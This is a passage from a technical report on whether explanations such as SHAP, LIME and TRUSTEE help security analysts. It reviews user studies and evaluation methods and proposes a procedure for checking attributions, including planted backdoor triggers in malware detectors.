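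Studies of people who use explanations measure three outcomes that are easy to confuse. Satisfaction is whether people like an explanation or find it clear, trust is whether they are willing to rely on the model, and decision accuracy is whether they make correct decisions about the alert, the model or the attack. Questionnaires are enough to measure satisfaction and trust, and *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) found that earlier experiments had concentrated on those two outcomes. Some later studies still do. For example, *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Security Enhancement* (2026), which adds SHAP to an intrusion detector, relies on self-reports from 15 participants and leaves measures of behaviour to future work.

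### What practitioners ask for

Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues (2023), in *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, interviewed 18 security practitioners, including front-line analysts, team leads and developers, about four kinds of explanation. The number who thought each would help was 15 for highlighted features, 14 for the model's confidence, 16 for similar past examples and 16 for the highlighted history of a file or address. Only three had seen highlighted features in a security tool, so most of the opinions about them came from people who hadn't used them.

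Ten participants wanted explanations to help them check whether the model was right, and nine wanted help understanding the security event. To understand the event, they asked for information that no attribution contains, such as which addresses to block and how colleagues had handled similar alerts. To check the model, they would compare the highlighted features with their own expertise, which tests plausibility, not faithfulness. Some participants saw the danger of wrong explanations, and one worried that such an explanation could lead an analyst to dismiss a real attack as a false alarm.

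Rastogi and colleagues surveyed 248 analysts and interviewed 24. During live triage, interviewees wanted a short summary, signs of compromise and next steps, and rarely mentioned using detailed feature scores. Analysts could therefore leave even a perfectly faithful attribution unread. Participants were also willing to accept less accurate outputs if the explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence.

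One of the paper's examples shows why that is risky. It contains three log entries: a failed login, a successful switch to the administrator account, and an outgoing connection. The recommended explanation describes an attack that begins with "brute-force access" and gives it a label for the Windows command shell. But the log contains only one failed password, and its commands are from a Unix-type system. The explanation is easy to follow, and a busy analyst might well accept it.

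Rastogi and colleagues also describe a small pilot in which analysts handled ten alerts with either basic explanations or ones adapted to their role. The adapted version cut the average time from 4.1 to 3.3 minutes and self-reported workload by 18%. Analysts' trust matched the model's confidence 82% of the time, up from 64%, but analysts who trust the model whenever its confidence is high will also trust it when it is confident and wrong. The paper doesn't report how many analysts took part or how accurate they were.

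### Experiments with alerts

*A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) is the earliest and cleanest comparison of alerts with and without SHAP. In it, 102 students judged whether a classifier's positive predictions were correct, seeing each of ten cases first without SHAP scores and then with them. Two later experiments used intrusion and security alerts. In *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025), an assistant chose which features to show. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) compared four styles of explanation.

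| Study | Participants | Condition | Accuracy | Seconds per alert | Own confidence | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weerts and colleagues | 102 students | No SHAP | 59% | – | – | – |
| | | SHAP | 61% | – | – | – |
| Singh and colleagues | 13 people, 12 of them new to intrusion detection systems | SHAP, all features | 65.4% | 187 | 79.9% | 5.23 |
| | | SHAP, selected features | 86.5% | 142 | 84.6% | 4.95 |
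| | | SHAP, free choice of features | 65.4% | 183 | 79.6% | 4.94 |
| Rajhans | 12 analysts and 12 graduate students | Model's confidence | 65% | 18.4 | – | 54.2 |
| | | Written reasons | 71% | 16.7 | – | 62.7 |
| | | "What if" conditions | 78% | 21.2 | – | 71.4 |
| | | Combined display | 82% | 19.1 | – | 77.9 |

Weerts and colleagues found no significant effect of SHAP, and their statistical test ruled out a difference of five percentage points or more. The cases came from census income data and had only five features, so an explanation could add little. With hundreds of features, SHAP might help more. In their written reflections, the students treated an intuitive explanation as evidence that the prediction was correct.

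Participants in Singh and colleagues' experiment had SHAP scores in every condition, so SHAP can't account for the gain. The gain suggests that people do better with fewer, well-chosen features. With all the features, accuracy was 21 points lower, but trust in the explanations was slightly higher. The difference in trust is too small to mean much with 13 people, but it shows that a trust questionnaire wouldn't have identified the better display.

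Each condition also included one false alarm. None of the 13 participants identified it correctly when shown all the features, while seven did when shown only the selected ones. The alerts differed between conditions, so the false alarm shown with the selected features may have been easier to identify.

In Rajhans's experiment, trust and accuracy rose together. Its "trust calibration" score comes from a questionnaire on which a higher score means more trust, whether or not that trust is warranted. The experiment also had no condition without explanations, and its recommendations came from a fixed template, so it can't show what happens when an explanation misrepresents a detector.

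The "what if" display is the most interesting one for attack diagnosis because using it is close to rerunning the model on an edited input. Where possible, participants could move a slider and see whether the recommendation changed. The display took the longest to use and required the most effort, but participants made significantly better decisions with it than with the model's confidence or written reasons.

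### When the model is wrong

Average accuracy can hide how people respond when a model is wrong, which matters most for diagnosing its failures. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reported results for correct and incorrect AI advice separately. Written explanations raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanations improved overall performance but didn't help people spot errors. The model's output in a successful evasion attack is wrong by definition, so following correct advice more often doesn't help an analyst investigate one.

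*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) defines false trust as the share of wrong answers among those a user judged correct. The AI in the experiment was right half the time, and participants earned a bonus for each correct judgment. They still judged more answers correct when they saw the model's reasoning or an explanation written after the answer. False trust was lowest when they saw arguments both for and against the answer. A list of only the highest positive attributions is also one-sided, which is another reason to show analysts the negative scores.

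In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), bar charts, a common way to display SHAP scores, showed no sign of helping people tell right AI suggestions from wrong ones. When people with AI experience initially disagreed with the AI, they switched to its suggestion in 59.0% of decisions where it was wrong and 53.0% where it was right. These figures are descriptive, so the gap may be noise. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), people with feature-based explanations rarely reached the right decision when the AI was wrong, and the few who did had disagreed with the feature weights.

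*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) is the best counterexample. Participants solved mazes with an AI that was right 80% of the time, and the explanation drew the AI's path. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed the path could see the mistake. It therefore makes sense that such explanations can reduce overreliance.

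A wrong SHAP score looks just like a right one, so a list of scores has nothing like the maze's wall to reveal an error. Security explanations would be more like the maze explanations if they pointed to something an analyst can check quickly, such as a line of code or a log entry. The maze explanations were also useful without being faithful, like those of Jacovi and Goldberg's imagined system. The researchers simulated the AI and drew the paths themselves, so the explanations had no model reasoning to reflect.

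### Plausible explanations that hide the problem

An unfaithful explanation that lists sensible features can raise an analyst's satisfaction and trust while making their decision worse, because it leaves out the odd feature that would have led them to reject the model.

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, studied how a misleading explanation affected trust among 41 experts in law and criminal justice. They built a bail classifier that used race and gender, which the experts considered unacceptable. They also prepared an explanation that left out both and used features the experts expected, such as earlier jail terms. Experts who saw this explanation were 9.8 times as likely to trust the classifier as those who saw its actual rules.

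That ratio implies that at most about one in ten of the experts who saw the real rules trusted the classifier. In a study of this size that is very few people, so the ratio is imprecise, though the direction of the effect is still clear. The experiment measured trust and the decision it led to, but not satisfaction. The explanation was a set of rules for the whole model, not scores for one output.

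Telling experts that an explanation is unfaithful may not stop them from trusting it. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (Han, Ektefaie and colleagues, 2023), 22 students and 22 doctors decided whether to recommend image classifiers. Each explanation highlighted either a relevant or an irrelevant part of the image and came with a faithfulness score, either very low (such as 0.05) or very high (such as 0.95). Participants who knew the subject based their trust on whether the highlighted part made sense, even though they could see the score.

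Participants with subject knowledge were right to reject a model when a faithful explanation showed that it relied on an irrelevant region, but they also trusted a model because of a sensible explanation, even though they had been told the explanation was unfaithful. People without subject knowledge tended to follow the faithfulness score. This result is weaker because the analysis kept only those who had misclassified all four images themselves, which someone guessing between two classes would do one time in 16. The models were also imaginary, and the study recruited none of the participants as security analysts.

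People sometimes notice bad explanations without a score. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), a study of 327 people, low-fidelity explanations reduced trust in a moderately accurate system, while high-fidelity ones did not. For a highly accurate system, both kinds reduced trust. *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024) suggests that people can identify misleading explanations when they can compare several, but are poor at it when they see only one, as most analysts do. Showing several doesn't guarantee a good choice, since many participants in Krishna and colleagues' study chose between conflicting attributions by intuition or by a method's reputation.

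### Choosing a method by stakeholder and task

Lukas and Garcia (2024), in *Bridging the Explanation Gap in AI Security*, propose choosing an explanation method by who needs it and for what. They cite a 2022 survey in which only one in five uses of explainable AI in security came with any evaluation of the explanations. Their proposal gives each stakeholder a task and a test:

- An end user wants to understand one decision. The test changes the features in the order the explanation ranks them and counts the changes needed to flip the model's label.
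- A model evaluator wants to understand the model's decisions in general. The test is the same, averaged over many inputs.
- A model's creator wants to improve it. The test removes the lowest-ranked features, retrains the model and measures the change in its performance.
- An attacker wants to copy the model. The test uses explanations to help choose training examples for a copy, then measures how well the copy agrees with the original.

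The paper's abstract refers to five evaluation techniques. The total is five if the two versions of the label-flipping test are counted separately, one replacing features with an outlier value and the other with the median.

Lukas and Garcia tried four methods on four models that detect malicious encrypted traffic from 38 features. One of the methods was RISE, which scores features by masking random subsets of them. These are the average numbers of changes needed to flip the label with the outlier value, where lower is better:

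| Model | LIME | SHAP | Anchor | RISE | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 1.5 | 5.2 | 9.7 | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 24.2 | 35.0 | 35.7 | 26.4 | 27.5 |
| Neural network | 8.2 | 7.2 | 7.1 | 13.8 | 16.7 |
| Support vector machine | 1.16 | 1.05 | 1.26 | 1.03 | 1.33 |

No method was best throughout, and on the gradient-boosted trees SHAP and Anchor did worse than a random feature order. The support vector machine's predictions flip so easily that the test barely distinguishes the methods. The outlier value was −1 for every feature, so some flips may have occurred because the inputs were unusual.

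The random baseline is a strength, and matching the test to the task is sensible. But the proposal is weakest for an analyst with a single alert, because a test on one input has high variance, as Lukas and Garcia acknowledge. The experiments also had no human participants, so they show which rankings flip a label quickly, but not whether an analyst who read those rankings would understand the decision.

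### Diagnosis against a known cause

Only two of these security studies, by Singh and colleagues and by Rajhans, scored people's decisions against known answers. In both, the answer was the type of alert, such as a real threat or a false positive, and participants were not asked which feature or trigger had caused the model's output. No controlled study found for this report tests whether attributions help security analysts identify a known cause. El-Mahmoud and colleagues' protocol-aware LIME was better at locating altered features, but they describe the benefit to analysts as a separate question.

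The closest experiment is Casper and colleagues' trigger-picking task, but it used synthesised images instead of attributions, and the participants weren't investigating security incidents.

The missing experiment would not be hard to design. Researchers could plant a trigger in a malware detector and confirm that it controls the output. They would then give some analysts an attribution that includes the trigger, others a plausible one that omits it, and the rest no attribution. Each analyst would name the cause of the output and state their confidence. Letting half of each group rerun the detector on edited files would also show whether direct testing helps analysts who were given the false explanation find the real cause.

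## A procedure for deciding whether to trust an attribution

Without such an experiment, a security team has to decide for itself how far to trust an attribution. The table sets out seven steps for doing so. If the team stops at a step, it no longer treats the attribution as evidence but continues the investigation by other means.

| Step | Reason | Stop if |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the claim | A bare list of scores predicts nothing in particular | No result could prove the claim wrong |
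| 2. Fix the explained output, baseline and value function | Changing any of them can change the top feature | Nobody can find out which settings the tool used |
| 3. Repeat the run | Sampling noise can look like a finding | The feature comes and goes between runs, even with more samples |
| 4. Compare with a random ranking and a randomised model | A list can look good without reflecting what the model learned | Random features do as well, or the randomised model gives the same list |
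| 5. Plant known causes similar to the suspected attack | This measures both misses and false alarms | The method names the cause about as often when it is absent |
| 6. Compare methods on matched settings | This exposes errors in the calculation | Two programs that should give the same scores don't |
| 7. Change the suspected feature in a realistic input and rerun the model | This tests the model directly | The output stays the same, whether the feature changes alone or with related ones |

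An analyst with one alert and two or three named features can go straight from step 2 to step 7, because a rerun is informative no matter how the analyst chose the edit. Steps 3 to 6 matter most when none of the named features looks suspicious, because the analyst then has no obvious edit to test. A team can do most of the work in those steps once per detector, before any incident.

### Stating the claim and fixing the settings

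An analyst can test a specific prediction, such as "replacing this file's certificate data with that of a similar harmless file will clear the alarm", but not a vague claim like "the certificate was important". Bilodeau and colleagues advise defining the task as concretely as that prediction before choosing a method. The analyst should write down the claim and its alternative before seeing the scores, because a list of ten features nearly always contains something that fits a plausible explanation.

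The sign of an attribution score is not enough to support a claim about the direction of a feature's effect. Bilodeau and colleagues studied one-feature models of the form $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn at random. They proved that, for some baselines, the sign of a SHAP or Integrated Gradients score gives the wrong direction for more than a quarter of these models.

The claim often determines the baseline as well. For the certificate claim, the baseline should be harmless files that the detector only narrowly passes. Bilodeau and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients generally did worse in their experiments with an all-zero baseline than with each feature's minimum value. They saw no way to know the right baseline in advance without strong knowledge of the data and model. For detectors built from trees, Sarpong and Commey recommend interventional TreeSHAP by default.

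### Repeat runs and controls

Repeat runs need different random seeds, since a fixed seed makes a noisy method look perfectly stable. The repeats take little time. El-Mahmoud and colleagues' protocol-aware version of LIME took about 1.7 seconds per explanation, so 20 repeats would take about 35 seconds. If the suspected feature appears in only some of the runs, the analyst should increase the number of samples before ruling it out.

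A random ranking provides a baseline for how likely a hit is by chance. In a detector with 38 features, any given feature has a 26% chance of landing in a random top ten, compared with 1% in a detector with 1,000 features. The random features should come from those present in the file, because deleting an absent feature can't change the output.

The randomised-model check needs a baseline too, because a sampling method gives somewhat different scores each time it runs, even on the same model. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) measures this sampling noise by explaining the original model twice and comparing the results. It found that methods based on removing features reliably pass the check.

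Methods that multiply a score by the feature's value can make this check misleading. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, found that the multiplication carries the input's structure into the explanation, so the results look similar whatever the model's parameters. Suppose a file has ten of 1,000 possible permissions, and the other 990 are recorded as zero. A trained model and a random one will both give non-zero scores only to those ten, so their top-10 overlap will be 100%. The analyst should instead compare how the two models rank the ten permissions. Kokhlikyan and colleagues also found that conclusions from images don't carry over directly to text, so a team should run the check on its own kind of data.

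Researchers still use this check. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), for example, randomises the last three layers of an image classifier, but treats the result as a complementary diagnostic because the test has known shortcomings. Decision trees have no network weights to randomise, so the natural equivalent is to train them on shuffled labels.

### Planting causes like the suspected one

A planted cause should resemble the suspected one in size, location and strength. If the team suspects a short string in a file's metadata, an attribution method's success at finding large coloured squares in photographs is almost irrelevant. The team also has to confirm that each altered model uses its planted cause.

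The clean controls should pair a model that ignores the pattern with an input that contains it. In tests by Adebayo and colleagues, attribution maps highlighted a tag even for models that ignored it, so using control inputs that lack the pattern would make the false-alarm rate look too low.

The cases should also be independent. Explaining fifty files on one backdoored detector is closer to running one test than fifty, because every explanation depends on how that detector learned its trigger.

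### Investigating a disagreement

Sarpong and Commey propose a short protocol for two methods that disagree:

1. Check that both explain the same output and divide the input into the same features.
2. Compare their value functions and baselines.
3. Measure each method's approximation error against a run with a much larger budget.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if everything so far matches.

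The first three points will resolve many disagreements, because the methods were measuring different quantities. The protocol is also a good way to catch faulty software. Exact interventional TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP should agree when they explain the same output with the same background files and KernelSHAP uses enough samples. If they don't, at least one program is wrong.

When two correctly computed methods disagree, the protocol can't determine which one to follow. It also doesn't check the path each method takes from the baseline to the input, and SHAP and Integrated Gradients disagree on the toy detector because their paths differ. The analyst should look for an edit to the input for which the methods predict different changes in the detector's output, then run the detector on the edited input.

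### A suspicion confirmed by changing the attack

Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, give a real example of the last step. They developed TRUSTEE, the tool that imitates a detector with a small decision tree, so it explains a whole model rather than a single alert. In one case, they examined a random forest trained on CIC-IDS2017, a traffic dataset with 13 kinds of attack. The forest perfectly detected one of them, Heartbleed, in which an attacker tricks a server into sending back part of its memory.

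TRUSTEE's full tree had 899 nodes, so the researchers kept only the three branches that covered the most traffic. One rule, based on the largest packet the server sent back, separated every Heartbleed connection from the rest. When they removed that feature, the total time between the server's packets separated them almost as well. The traffic recordings showed that the attacker had never closed the connection between requests, which made those times unusually long.

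This suggested that the forest might have learned a habit of the people who recorded the attack. Jacobs and colleagues tested this by generating 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks with the same tool but closing each connection once the server had leaked its data, and the forest missed all of them.

The edit was realistic, since a real attacker can easily close a connection, and the result leaves little doubt that the forest was unreliable. The test confirmed the suspicion about open connections, but it doesn't support everything in the explanation. The new attacks had about the same maximum packet size as the old ones, so the tree's main rule would still have caught them. Closing a connection may also change other features, such as its total duration, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the time between packets. The original perfect score was already weak evidence, because the test data contained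 as few as three Heartbleed samples.

Jacobs and colleagues warn that altered data must consist of realistic inputs that the model ought to handle. If an analyst edits the actual file and the edited file still works, the features extracted from it belong to a file that could exist.

### An illustrative record

Sarpong and Commey's reporting checklist (July 2026) has ten items covering the question, the method and the evidence. The entries below are invented. In this example, a neural network has passed a file that the team knows to be malicious, and the team suspects that a string in the file's metadata triggers a backdoor.

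| Item | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| R1. Model and explained output | The detector version that made the error; logit for "harmless" |
| R2. Features and display | 2,000 header fields and strings; signed scores, not rescaled |
| R3. Baseline | 200 malicious files that the detector narrowly flags |
| R4. Value function | Interventional |
| R5. Path or sampling | KernelSHAP, 20,000 altered files per explanation |
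| R6. Mathematical guarantees | Scores add up to the difference from the baseline; no promise about changing one feature |
| R7. Randomness | 20 seeds; the string is in the top ten every time |
| R8. Sanity check | The order of the scores changes completely when the network's weights are random |
| R9. Faithfulness and stability | Removing the top ten features lowers the score far more than removing ten random ones; scores barely change for near-identical files |
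| R10. Known failure modes | Several strings may be interchangeable; some altered files are unrealistic |

Sarpong and Commey's checklist is a proposal, not an agreed standard. It covers the disclosure of authors' choices but sets no pass mark, so a team could complete every line for an unfaithful attribution. One of their examples, for a credit-risk model, reports an infidelity of 0.012 with nothing to compare it with. An attribution of all zeros would get an even lower (better) score if the test's noise hardly changed the model's output. For attack diagnosis, the record also needs to include how often the method found planted causes, how often it raised false alarms, and what happened when someone changed the suspected feature.

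### An illustrative decision

Suppose the team trains 50 detectors with planted trigger strings and 50 clean controls. The method finds the planted string in 43 of the 50 backdoored detectors, or 86% (95% interval 74% to 93%). It also flags a metadata string in 5 of the 50 controls, or 10% (95% interval 4% to 21%).

Before seeing the attribution, the team put the chance of a backdoor at 20%. The attribution for the missed file now names a metadata string. By Bayes' rule, the chance becomes

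$$\frac{0.20 \times 0.86}{0.20 \times 0.86 + 0.80 \times 0.10} \approx 68\%$$

The chance is about 46% at the pessimistic ends of both intervals, where the hit rate is 73.8% and the false-alarm rate is 21.4%. Both rates are unlikely to be that bad at once, so 46% is a conservative allowance for sampling error. The prior matters at least as much. If the team had started from a prior of 1%, the same attribution would have raised the chance only to 8%.

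Whether 46% or 68% is enough depends on what the team wants to do. Let $C$ be the cost of acting when the suspicion is wrong, and $M$ the cost of failing to act when it is right. Acting is worthwhile if the chance $p$ of a backdoor satisfies

$$p > \frac{C}{C + M}$$

For clearing a model, the comparison runs the other way, and the chance of a backdoor has to be low enough. These costs are also invented:

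| Action | Assumed costs | Chance of a backdoor required | Is the attribution enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open an inquiry | Missing a backdoor costs 3 times as much as a needless inquiry | Above 25% | Yes, even at 46% |
| Block all traffic containing the string | Needless blocking costs 9 times as much as waiting | Above 90% | No, even at 68% |
| Clear the model | Clearing a backdoored model costs 49 times as much as a needless delay | Below 2% | No, even if the method finds nothing |

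The attribution changes the decision about an inquiry, because the original 20% fell short of the threshold. To justify blocking, the team needs a further test. Starting from 46%, a positive result would have to be about ten times as likely with a backdoor as without one. Starting from 68%, about four times as likely is enough. Adding the string to other malicious files could easily be a strong enough test, if most of them then pass and other strings of the same length have no effect.

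Clearing the model is much harder. If the method identifies no metadata string, the chance of a backdoor falls from 20% to 3.7%, or to 7.7% if we use the pessimistic ends of the intervals. Both are above the 2% limit.

The intervals also assume that the real trigger is as easy to find as the planted ones. If the method would find a fainter trigger only 40% of the time, the chance of a backdoor after a positive result falls from 68% to 50%, which is still enough to justify an inquiry. But the chance after a negative result rises from 3.7% to 14%, so a negative result loses most of its reassurance. Jacobs and colleagues make a similar point about TRUSTEE: one confirmed shortcut is enough to show that a model can't be trusted, but a search that finds no shortcuts doesn't show that the model is trustworthy.

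### When the tests conflict

Averaging the results is a mistake because good stability could then offset poor fidelity. El-Mahmoud and colleagues avoid this with what they call a noncompensatory audit, which keeps six results separate, including alignment with the model, stability, agreement between methods and cost. A team deciding whether to trust an attribution has to identify which results its claim depends on and require each of those to be adequate.

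When a claim concerns one input, rerunning the model on a realistic edit of that input should normally outweigh a general fidelity score. El-Mahmoud and colleagues prove that if a metric runs the model on impossible inputs, the metric's value can depend on behaviour that never occurs in use. If a method did badly on planted causes but the edit it suggested changes the output, the finding about that edit still stands, though the method deserves less trust next time.

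Another case from Jacobs and colleagues shows the opposite conflict, where a good explanation is followed by an edit that has no effect. A neural network classified sessions as VPN or ordinary traffic from their first 784 bytes. TRUSTEE's tree reproduced all the network's decisions on the test data using only three bytes. Three were enough because the dataset was flawed. Ordinary sessions included an Ethernet header and about 90% of the VPN sessions didn't, so the same byte position held different information in each class.

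The researchers then changed those three bytes in the VPN sessions to resemble ordinary traffic. If the tree had described the network accurately, the network would have misclassified every VPN session. Instead, the network's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stayed at 0.955.

| Bytes altered | F1 score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.955 |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | 0.856 |
| 0 to 63 | 0.734 |
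| 0 to 127 | 0.398 |

The tree correctly indicated that the network could tell the classes apart from headers, but the network did not need the specific bytes the tree identified, because other header bytes carried the same information. If a single edit has no effect, an analyst should therefore change related features together before dropping the suspicion. Larger edits can create unrealistic inputs, however. Scrambling 128 bytes produces headers unlike any real ones, which may explain some of the fall to 0.398.

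### When the analyst can only query the model

An analyst without the model's weights or training data can't randomise the model or plant a cause in it. LIME and KernelSHAP still work, and TRUSTEE needs only predictions, though it can need a great many. One set of repeat runs on the Heartbleed forest used 593,123 samples per run, which would be impractical on a service that limits queries.

The team can plant causes in a similar detector of its own and test whether the attribution method finds them. This is weaker evidence about the vendor's detector, so a good result justifies following up a lead but not ruling anything out.

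The last step is the most valuable one here because it needs only queries. To find which way a numerical feature moved the output in their experiments, Bilodeau and colleagues made 20 copies of the input, changed only that feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction, and compared the average output on the two sides. Checking ten named numerical features this way would take 200 queries, while an on/off feature takes one.

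If the service returns a verdict but no score, the analyst can't see small effects and has to look for edits that flip the verdict. The analyst should also resubmit the original input at the end of the session, because a vendor can update a hosted model without notice, and a changed verdict might be due to the update rather than the edit.
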